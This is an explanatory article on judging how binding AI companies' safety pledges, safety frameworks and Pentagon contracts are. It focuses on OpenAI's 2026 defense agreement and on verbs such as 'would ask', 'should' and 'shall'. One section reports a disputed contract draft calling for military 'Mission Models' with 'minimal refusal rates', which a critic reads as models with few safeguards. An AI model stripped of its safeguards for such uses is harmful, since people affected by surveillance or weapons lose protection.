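# Reading hedged language in AI company commitments and government contracts

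## Kinds of commitment and what makes one binding

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make promises about how people may use their systems and how they will control the risks. They publish rules for customers and plans for testing new models, sign pledges to governments, and negotiate contracts with departments such as the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Some of these promises give somebody else a right to enforce them. Others a company can drop whenever it likes, and the two sorts often sound equally firm. Compare:

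> "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams ..."

> A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

The first is part of a pledge that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. To check whether companies had kept it, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to devise their own yes-or-no tests in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, because the pledge gave no way to decide when a team counts as empowered. Nobody can penalize a company for failing to empower a team.

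The second paraphrases a duty in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It identifies who has the duty and what they must do, and the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if they fail. That makes the duty binding, which from here on means that someone other than the promiser can enforce it, with a consequence for a breach. A binding duty isn't necessarily strict. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the framework has to explain how the developer approaches a set list of matters. The developer is largely free to choose the approach.

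### Eight kinds of text, from a remark to a statute

An executive's remark has the least legal force. A chief executive who tells reporters or staff what a contract forbids gives the customer no new right, and owes the public little beyond not deceiving it. Such remarks are still useful as clues. On March 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an internal memo on X announcing changes to the company's agreement with the Pentagon. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) complains that key terms on military surveillance were being rewritten in public through such posts, while the full agreement was not public.

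A company blog post is a little better because the company has approved the words, but it too describes duties that, if they exist, are set out somewhere else. Tillipman notes that OpenAI's own account of the deal used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably without identifying the legal instrument. The type of instrument matters because it determines what either side can do about a breach.

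In a voluntary pledge to a government, a company promises to behave in a certain way, but the government gets no legal right to enforce the promise. Sixteen companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies signed a newer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

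A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Frameworks usually require certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. By itself, a framework is a promise to nobody in particular. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, objects that AI laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a law can make a company's commitment binding without any change in the commitment's wording.

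A usage policy binds the developer's customers and requires very little of the developer. The developer publishes rules on what customers may do with its models, and customers owe it a duty to follow them because they accepted its terms. The developer can grant one customer an exception, and a person whom a customer harms with the model will usually have no claim under the policy.

A signed contract creates duties that each side can enforce against the other. Tillipman stresses that contracts, unlike statutes, bind only the parties who signed them. Someone whose data the Pentagon analyzes with a commercial model cannot sue under the vendor's contract. The vendor's own remedies for a breach depend on the kind of contract. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and contain whatever dispute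 procedure the parties negotiated. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon arose over which limits a contract of this kind may include.

Everyone within the scope of a statute or regulation owes compliance to the state, whether they agreed to it or not. A legislature passes a statute, and an agency or ministry then writes regulations under powers that the statute gives it. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act also extends protections for whistleblowers. Its scope is fairly exact. According to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models, with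 a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

A regulation can matter as much as the statute it implements. South Korea's AI Framework Act exempts AI used only for national defense or national security, but a presidential decree defines which AI qualifies, so someone reading the Act alone could not tell how far the exemption reaches. This example comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which examined rules in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law.

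Data from Schwab and colleagues also show why a document's legal status alone is only a rough guide. They coded the wording of each provision separately from the legal status of the document containing it, and the two varied independently. Of 94 provisions worded as requirements ("must"), most were in documents with no binding force. Formally non-binding guidance can also compel companies in practice. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet an expert they interviewed said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", because of pressure from bidding and procurement. In the United Arab Emirates, a central bank guidance note is formally non-binding, but a licensed institution that ignores it risks its license. The evidence for these cases comes from interviews and expert review, since the legal texts would not reveal them. They are a reason to consider the relationship between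 the parties as well as the document's legal status.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization*, a political science paper by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), proposes three dimensions for describing how law-like an international arrangement is without deciding whether it is "really" law. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A statute that caps emissions of a named pollutant scores high on all three because residents have to obey it, the cap is a number, and courts and agencies apply it.

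Obligation means that a rule legally commits a party, so that others can judge the party's conduct by legal standards and seek legal remedies. The treaty on diplomatic relations provides that an embassy's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be", so a state whose files are seized can bring a legal claim. The 1992 international statement on managing forests has "Non-Legally Binding" in its title, so a state that dislikes its neighbor's logging can complain but has no legal claim under the statement. Drafters can also soften an obligation without removing it. A duty may apply only after a party has considered its own circumstances, or the text may ask a party merely to "endeavor" to do something. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

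Precision means that the rule specifies what conduct it requires or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is much more precise than "do not drive recklessly." A more precise rule is not always more demanding. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" might slow people down more than a limit of 55 if they would have driven at 50 anyway and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal.

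Delegation means the parties have given a third party authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase whose meaning courts have spent more than a century working out. By contrast, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to anyone outside the parties.

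The Sherman Act example shows that vague wording can work well when an independent body fills it in. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such body exists, the actors a rule should govern mostly interpret it themselves. They therefore give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, when they rank combinations of the three. Tillipman finds a similar problem of self-interpretation in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Its disclosed limits refer to existing law and defense policy, and the Pentagon is the first and often the only interpreter of both at the moment of use. Courts and dispute bodies may later disagree with its interpretation, possibly years afterward.

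Applying this scheme to AI companies requires caution because it was designed for relations between states, which have no common legislature or police. An AI company operates under domestic law, which may bind it to its promises in other ways. The scheme also deliberately leaves out compliance, so it does not establish whether a company will keep an unenforceable pledge or a government will break a contract.

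### Six questions to put to any commitment

The table turns the three dimensions into six questions. They are a reading aid written for this reference, and no court or agency uses them as a test. The questions about the governing text and the verb come from obligation, and the question about conditions comes from both obligation and precision. Delegation is broad, so the table divides it into questions about interpretation, detection and consequences.

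| Question | Dimension | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text governs? | Obligation | The statute in force, or the current signed contract | A post or press release about it |
| How strong is the verb? | Obligation | "Shall", "must" | "Should", "endeavor", "would ask" |
| What conditions narrow it? | Obligation and precision | None, or exceptions with stated limits | An exception that the promiser alone can invoke |
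| Who interprets it? | Delegation | A court, arbitrator or regulator | The party whose conduct it limits |
| Who can see a breach? | Delegation | An outsider with access and a duty to report | Only the party that committed it |
| What follows from one? | Delegation | A penalty, termination or court order | Bad publicity |

The verb "would ask" is an example of precatory language, wording that expresses a wish and creates no duty.

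The definition of what a promise covers can contain conditions that are easy to miss. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not cover a company's next model if it was weaker than GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the measure from the industry frontier to the most advanced model each company had itself produced. This could bring more models under the commitments without changing the list of promised actions.

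The 2026 accord can be tested against the whole table. Its governing text is easy to find because Trump published it, with one page of terms and one of signatures. The terms use the verb "should". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is weak on interpretation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord does better on detection, because an outside auditor could notice a failure that the company's staff had missed or chosen to ignore. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord gives no outsider the power to make the board act. According to Basu (2026), in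 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only "a start". Basu also notes its vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

### Why people hedge

Weak answers in the table do not show that anyone acted in bad faith. A hedge is a word or clause that weakens a promise or makes it conditional, and honest drafters routinely use hedges, partly because they cannot foresee everything. Europe's original competition rules banned price-fixing by name, then added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, because the drafters knew they could not list every harmful agreement in advance. A developer writing about models it has not yet trained can foresee even less.

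A related reason is the need to adapt. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for international AI rules, argues that binding law is rigid and slow to agree, while softer arrangements give the parties time to learn but put less pressure on them to comply. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, likewise find that states and firms often prefer softer commitments for practical reasons. Soft commitments sometimes become firmer over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly urged action in general terms, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. Safety frameworks have also become somewhat firmer in California.

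Liability also gives lawyers a reason to be cautious. Once a statute requires a company to comply with its own framework, the company can be penalized for breaking any unqualified commitment in it. SB 53 may therefore encourage blander frameworks, even from companies that intend to do everything they describe. Secrecy can also be legitimate. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and may lack the authority to disclose information it has shared with a government. Governments have their own reasons for wanting flexible terms. In Tillipman's account, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a system during an operation.

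The self-serving reasons are just as real. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The vaguer the pledge, the harder it is to prove that nothing has changed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarizes an argument by Schuett that companies have a strong incentive to comply superficially with their own safety plans because pausing development is expensive. Competition pushes in the same direction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contends that when one laboratory loosens its standards, the market rewards others for following. Altman told OpenAI staff in March 2026 to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

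The same clause often serves both kinds of motive, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which one prevailed. But a reader can check whether the hedge fits the reason given for it. Uncertainty about future models is a good reason to keep the right to revise a safety plan, but a poor reason to revise it without telling anyone. Similarly, a company can reasonably cite security for staying silent about its insider-threat program, but security is a much weaker reason for silence about research into cancer detection or climate change, which the 2023 commitments also covered. Wang and colleagues make roughly this distinction, though they concede that complete openness even about such research could conflict with a company's commercial interests.

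## Finding the text that governs

Late on Friday, February 27, 2026, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Altman said the agreement reflected the company's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force". That evening, the public had Altman's description of the principles but none of the contract's text.

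The governing text is the current signed version of the document that determines what each party owes. A reader who starts with a headline looks for the statement it reports, then an excerpt from the agreement, then the signed agreement itself, and then any later modifications. The agreement may incorporate outside policies and may include an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in case they conflict. With defense contracts, outsiders usually can't complete this search, and what they can safely conclude depends on how far they get.

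### What OpenAI published

The next day OpenAI posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also quotes two paragraphs of the contract. Those paragraphs don't contain the phrase "mass domestic surveillance". They permit use "for all lawful purposes" and rule out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with a list of legal authorities. Whether that amounts to the red line on surveillance is open to interpretation, but the red line is OpenAI's summary, and by OpenAI's account the Pentagon accepted the wording of the clause.

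OpenAI makes several assurances in the post without quoting the contract. It writes that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the technical safeguards around the model), that security-cleared staff will be "in the loop", and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. All of this may be in the agreement. But a right to terminate can be broad or nearly useless depending on how much notice the company has to give and how long the government gets to fix the problem, and OpenAI has published neither of these terms.

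In its post, OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. Tillipman examines this claim in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* and finds limited support for it. The excerpt cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties had that edition in mind. The surveillance authorities have no such date. (The "1978" in the name of the surveillance act is the year Congress passed it, and Congress has amended it repeatedly since.) The excerpt doesn't settle the question, which depends on contract language that is not public. If the contract incorporates these authorities as in effect on a certain day, OpenAI is right, and the contract sets a real limit beyond current law. If it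 follows them as amended, Congress or the Pentagon could widen the permitted uses without changing the contract.

An excerpt can show that an agreement contains certain words, provided whoever published it quoted them accurately, but it can't show what the agreement leaves out. Another clause may define the quoted terms, make an exception to them or override them, and the party that chose the excerpt had reasons for choosing it. Critics also can't infer from two paragraphs that the rest of the contract contains no stronger ban.

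In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, the surveillance-policy advocate Laperruque (2026) carefully presents the gaps as questions for OpenAI to answer. One is what "tracking" and "monitoring" mean, since the laws the contract cites generally don't define them and OpenAI has not suggested that the contract does.

### Modifications, incorporated policies and precedence

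On Monday, March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI updated its post on the agreement with two new sentences of contract language on domestic surveillance, covering commercially acquired data. OpenAI wrote that it and the Pentagon had "worked together to add" the language. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from sources familiar with the deal, that the parties had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it. Until they signed, the safer assumption was that the February 27 text still governed.

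In the same update, OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services. This promise is easy to mistake for contract language, but neither of the two quoted sentences mentions it. OpenAI's post and Altman also differ on what it would take to reverse the promise. The post refers to "a new agreement", whereas Altman, as quoted by Axios, referred to "a follow-on modification" of the existing one, which could be a short amendment. Laperruque asks whether the exclusion is a lasting policy, and whether an intelligence agency could get around it by having another part of the Pentagon run tasks for it.

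Contracts also incorporate outside documents by reference, so the reader needs to know the name and edition of each one and who can rewrite it. OpenAI's excerpt names the weapons directive, but it also relies on "applicable DoD directives" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" without identifying them. The Pentagon writes its own directives, so if a contract follows them as amended, the department can change its own limits. A vendor can likewise change the terms when a contract incorporates its usage policy "as updated from time to time".

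Precedence matters when two clear provisions conflict. Suppose OpenAI's filters block a lawful use. The Pentagon can point to "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI can point to its discretion over the safety stack. Tillipman concludes that which provision controls depends on language neither side has released.

### Whose terms are the default

Tillipman's article points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, although much of the commentary in early 2026 discussed whether a company may do this as if the question were new. How far they can restrict it depends on the type of contract, what the parties negotiate, and the government's purchasing route. The table summarizes the article's account of five routes. Two are parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. Another runs through the General Services Administration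 (GSA), which negotiates master agreements that other agencies can order from.

| Purchasing route | Whose terms are the default | Room for the agency to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (Part 12) | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | It can request wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants more in return |
| Enterprise license | The existing software agreement, usually on commercial terms | Small, because new AI terms mean renegotiating the whole deal |
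| GSA schedule | The master agreement that GSA negotiated | Small for the agency placing the order |
| Negotiated procurement (Part 15) | Terms tailored to the purchase | The broadest under the regulation, but slow and costly |
| Other transaction agreement | Neither side's | Whatever the parties negotiate |

Which document to read first depends on the procurement route. When an agency adds an AI assistant to office software it already licenses, the first document to check is the base license. In a commercial purchase, a ban on surveillance may just be the usage policy that every customer accepts, so readers should be somewhat skeptical if the company advertises it as a hard-won concession. No regulation makes the vendor's policy the starting point for an other transaction agreement, so a reader should not assume that the policy applies unless the parties wrote it in.

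Commercial defaults disadvantage the government too. According to Tillipman, the purchasing routes that leave a vendor's restrictions in place also make it hard for an agency to obtain audit rights, data protections and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. Negotiated procurement would help, but agencies often avoid it for AI because it takes too long.

### When the model arrives through another company

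The military often gets a model from an integrator, a company that builds other firms' technology into its own system and sells the result, rather than from the model's developer. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, much of the Pentagon's AI procurement money has gone to the data analytics company Palantir and to Anduril. A search limited to the developers' own contracts would therefore miss a lot.

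When the Pentagon gets a model through an integrator, there are at least two contracts, one between the Pentagon and the integrator and another between the integrator and the developer. Because a contract binds only its parties, a restriction in the developer's contract binds the Pentagon only if the integrator includes it in the Pentagon's contract. In 2023, someone who read only OpenAI's terms would have wrongly concluded that the Pentagon wasn't using its models. The terms forbade military use, but TechRadar reports that several OpenAI employees have since revealed that the Pentagon was using the models. The Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which had a license to use OpenAI's technology.

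The model inside a product can also change while the product keeps its name. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes how Anthropic's model supported Maven, the Palantir system that the US military used for targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Palantir's work had moved to other models by September. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that he also said Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. OpenAI's published excerpts don't show whether their limits apply to ChatGPT inside Maven, which would depend on the agreement that covers that use.

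### The prototype agreements and the 400 pages

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. All four were other transaction agreements for prototypes. OpenAI's appears to be the one the Pentagon had already announced in June. A ceiling is the most the government might pay, so "a $200 million contract" is a loose description. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, shows that the government had obligated, or legally committed, only about $2 million. The record also shows that the parties extended the end date from June 2026 to June 2027, but it contains none of the agreement's terms.

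Even records like this are hard to find. Poulson explains that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, and that the database that listed them has been losing its anonymous public access. Poulson also found a separate $3.5 million OpenAI contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which was active when OpenAI made its March 2 statement about the NSA. Cyber Command and the NSA are separate organizations, so the contract doesn't contradict the statement. But it means OpenAI had more than one Pentagon contract, and a limit in one doesn't necessarily apply under another.

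In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that the company and the government were withholding "the only proof that matters: the contract itself". The outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and in September it obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as the four prototype agreements and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

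The pages show a much closer relationship than a software sale. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements include an information-sharing provision, under which the Pentagon may brief the companies on missions and threats, and the companies advise it on its AI strategy. The companies also agreed to join tabletop exercises and to forecast the risks of their future models.

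A February 27 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covers the classified network. It partly corroborates OpenAI's post, because it provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff, including in combatant commands. Those engineers would help the government use the system, whereas OpenAI's further claim, that safety researchers would be in the loop, is about oversight. The amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The heading is evidence that the parties addressed oversight, but not of who oversees whom or whether OpenAI can stop a use it objects to.

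Biddle notes that none of the documents released for Google or xAI has an oversight section. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. Comparing OpenAI's February 2026 amendment with its rivals' earlier prototype paperwork would be unfair to the rivals. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, but outsiders cannot confirm or refute that because of the redactions.

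### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One clause in the release caused an argument over whether it had ever been in force. The clause is in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), P00003 lists what OpenAI has to deliver, including the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a model declining to do what a user asks. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded version of the agreement, P00003.

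There were good reasons to think the clause was part of the deal. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed documents and no drafts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. When the outlet asked for confirmation, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon replied that this was the signed and executed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, was then unsure what the document was, but suggested that it might be a draft and that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of the error and said he would look into sharing the correct version, then stopped responding. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that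 the government would provide the correct one, but gave no definite timeline. By early December 2026 no news outlet appeared to have reported its release.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and described the document as a Pentagon draft that OpenAI had rejected. The Pentagon's denial was narrower. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if a superseded version had contained the phrase, or if the current contract had the same effect in different words.

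The denials may well be right. Two texts can share a modification number if the parties revise a draft before signing it, which would reconcile the February 6 signature with OpenAI's account. OpenAI and the Pentagon have seen the executed contract, but both have an interest in denying the clause. The Intercept also has an interest, since it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the text beneath it, so the amendment doesn't resolve the matter.

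Both accounts support the conclusion that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language. It is less clear what such a model would do, because the document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase likely means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also describe a model that no longer refuses routine military questions.

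### Keeping the versions apart

The dispute shows why a modification number is not enough to identify a text. A signature proves agreement only to the words attached to it, so a reader should check whether the signature page and the disputed clause belong to the same document. It also helps to list what is public for each version, as shown below for OpenAI's agreement.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What is public |
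|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Signed agreement to version P00003 | The signed document, but not an undisputed text of P00003 |
| Disputed | P00003 with "minimal refusal rates" | A redacted copy that both parties call a draft |
| February 27 | Amendment for classified networks | A redacted copy, with nothing visible under "System Oversight" |
| February 28 | OpenAI's excerpts | Two paragraphs |
| March 2 | Added surveillance language | Two sentences, unsigned when Axios reported on them |
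| March 31 | Latest change to the procurement record | The date, but no contract wording |

An update to a procurement entry can be purely administrative, so the last two rows together don't establish that the parties signed the surveillance language on March 31.

Web pages need the same care. OpenAI's post is still dated February 28, although it now opens with language added on March 2. Someone who cites it by its date could easily attribute the later language to the earlier agreement. Saving a copy of such a page and noting the date of the visit helps prevent this mistake.

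## Grading the verb: "would ask", "intended", "should" and "shall"

The verb is the quickest clue to whether a sentence in the governing text creates a duty. "The supplier shall delete the data within 30 days" creates one, while "The supplier intends to delete the data within 30 days" describes a plan, which the supplier may be able to change without breaking a promise.

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation defines some of these words. "Shall" is imperative, and "must" means the same thing. "Should" marks an expected course of action, to be followed unless it is inappropriate in a particular case. "May" gives permission, but "no person may" means that nobody has permission. The overhauled rules that the Department of Energy (2026) has published keep this exception. The Office of the Federal Register's *Principles of Clear Writing*, a drafting guide for regulations, likewise treats "should"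 as an obligation that falls short of absolute necessity.

These definitions don't automatically apply to the Pentagon's prototype AI deals, which are other transaction agreements and fall outside the regulation. If the parties wrote their own definitions, those would control. The regulation's definitions are still decent evidence of what government lawyers normally mean by these words.

The softer words have no official ranking, so the table orders them by their usual strength, assuming each appears in a signed contract. Outsiders can enforce little in a blog post, even if it uses "shall".

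| Wording | What it usually does | Is it a breach if the thing doesn't happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Expresses a wish | No |
| Would ask | Describes a request, perhaps one nobody has made yet | No |
| Aim | Names a goal | No |
| Intend | States a present plan | No, because plans can change |
| Expect | Makes a prediction, or gives a polite instruction | Usually not |
| Commit to | Makes a promise, if a definite action follows | Depends on the action |
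| Should | Recommends, with room for exceptions | Usually not |
| Will | Promises or predicts | Usually, but a party can dispute it |
| Shall, must | Imposes a duty | Yes |
| Shall not, must not | Prohibits | Yes |

"Commit to" is the hardest verb to grade because its strength depends on what follows it. Others can check a company's commitment to publish its test results before each release, but not a commitment to "safety".

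"Hope" and "would ask" are precatory, meaning that they express a wish or request. Courts often encounter such language in wills. Suppose a woman leaves her house to her brother "in the hope that he will let our cousin live there". A court will usually decide that the brother owns the house outright and owes the cousin nothing, because the woman could have created a trust or attached a condition and did neither. Similarly, in contract law, a request made during negotiations becomes a duty only if the other side agrees to it.

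### When context overrides the verb

A leading case on "shall" in government purchasing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016). Under a federal statute, the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall" reserve a contract for veteran-owned small businesses if it expects at least two of them to bid and the price to be fair. The provision began by mentioning the department's annual goals for such contracts, and the government argued that the duty existed only to meet those goals. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), the Court unanimously rejected this argument, treating the language about goals as an introduction that didn't limit the command after it. The Court also pointed out that Congress had used "may" in neighboring subsections, which suggested that it had chosen "shall" deliberately.

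Even so, the Court wrote only that "shall" *usually* connotes a requirement. The University of Texas' *Should You Use "Shall"?* (2023) reports that Black's Law Dictionary lists five meanings for the word, including "should" and "may". So a reader has to check whether the rest of the document treats a "shall" sentence as a duty, for example by attaching a consequence to a breach.

"Will" causes more disagreement. In a discussion on Wifcon (2001), a website about federal contracting, one participant quoted what appears to be the drafting guide for the procurement rules, which uses "will" for an anticipated future action. Another warned that purely commercial contracts commonly use "will" to impose a duty. A software company's lawyers and a Pentagon contracting officer could therefore read the same "will" differently.

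This could matter for the contract language OpenAI published, which says its system "will not be used" to direct certain autonomous weapons but "shall not be used" for certain surveillance. Following *Kingdomware*, someone could argue that the change of verb was deliberate and the weapons limit is only a prediction. That's probably wrong, because the sentence limits a permission, and a prediction would be out of place there. Using one verb for both limits would have avoided the argument.

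### Missing subjects

The University of Texas article suggests testing "shall" by replacing it with "has a duty to" and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense. OpenAI's surveillance clause fails the test, since an AI system can't have a duty not to be used for something. Somebody else must owe the duty, and the passive voice lets the drafter avoid saying who. The Office of the Federal Register illustrates the problem with "The material will be delivered. By whom?"

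In OpenAI's excerpts, the sentence that grants permission has a clear subject, "The Department of War may use the AI System", whereas the limits on surveillance, weapons and law enforcement are all in the passive voice. Those limits presumably bind the Pentagon, because it is the customer. Any use of AI in autonomous systems also "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing", but it is less clear who has to do this. The Pentagon is more likely, because the sentence cites one of its directives, but the excerpt doesn't rule out a role for OpenAI or for whichever company builds the weapon.

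### Altman's "We would ask"

On Thursday, February 26, 2026, the day before OpenAI reached its classified deal, Sam Altman sent staff a memo about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes parts of it. Altman wrote that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or for lethal weapons that operate autonomously, and that it wanted people to stay involved when automated systems make high-stakes decisions. He called these the company's main red lines. Then he described the deal OpenAI would seek:

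> "We would ask for the contract to cover any use except ..."

The exceptions were illegal uses and those "unsuited to cloud deployments, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons."

"Would ask" describes a request that OpenAI planned to make. According to Axios's summary of the memo, Altman wrote that he "will draw the same red lines" as Anthropic. That fairly reflects the beliefs he expressed, but it is much firmer than "would ask".

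The memo was addressed to employees. It described what their company would ask the Pentagon for, but made no promise about the result. The Pentagon could have agreed to those terms, but the memo wasn't an offer to it.

The exception covers uses that are illegal or unsuited to the cloud, but not uses that OpenAI merely objects to. Surveillance can run in a data center, so if "such as" only gives examples of those two grounds, the contract would still allow lawful domestic surveillance. Altman may instead have meant to exclude both named uses whether or not they are legal, which would fit his red lines better. His red line on high-stakes decisions is not among the examples.

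The published passages also don't explain what OpenAI would do if the Pentagon refused, which was a real possibility because the Pentagon was already insisting on "all lawful purposes". Altman came closest when he wrote that OpenAI would see whether there was a deal that "fits with our principles". This implies that the company might walk away, but leaves it to decide what fits. The omission has ordinary reasons, since negotiators rarely announce the point at which they would give up, and Altman couldn't promise that the Pentagon would agree. The talks hadn't finished, so "would ask" described them accurately.

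The next table compares the request with the contract language that OpenAI later published.

| Subject | The memo's request | The published contract language |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any use outside the exceptions | The Pentagon "may use" the system "for all lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | Excludes "domestic surveillance" | February 27: "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed authorities |
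| | | Added March 2: "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" |
| Weapons | Excludes "autonomous offensive weapons" | "Will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | Not among the examples | Will not take over decisions that require human approval under the same authorities |
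| Uses unsuited to the cloud | Excluded | No such exception, though OpenAI's post describes the deployment as cloud-only |

The February 27 agreement used much stronger verbs than the memo but prohibited a narrower set of acts. "Would ask" became "shall not", and "domestic surveillance" became "unconstrained monitoring". This may well be a good trade for OpenAI to have made, since nobody can enforce a wish. The language added on March 2 restored the term "domestic surveillance" and introduced a new hedge, "intentionally".

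OpenAI seems to have done better on its technical requests. A source told Axios that the company also wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring, have security-cleared researchers track how the Pentagon used the system, and confine the models to the cloud. OpenAI promises all three in its post, though not in the contract language it quotes there.

### Google's "should not"

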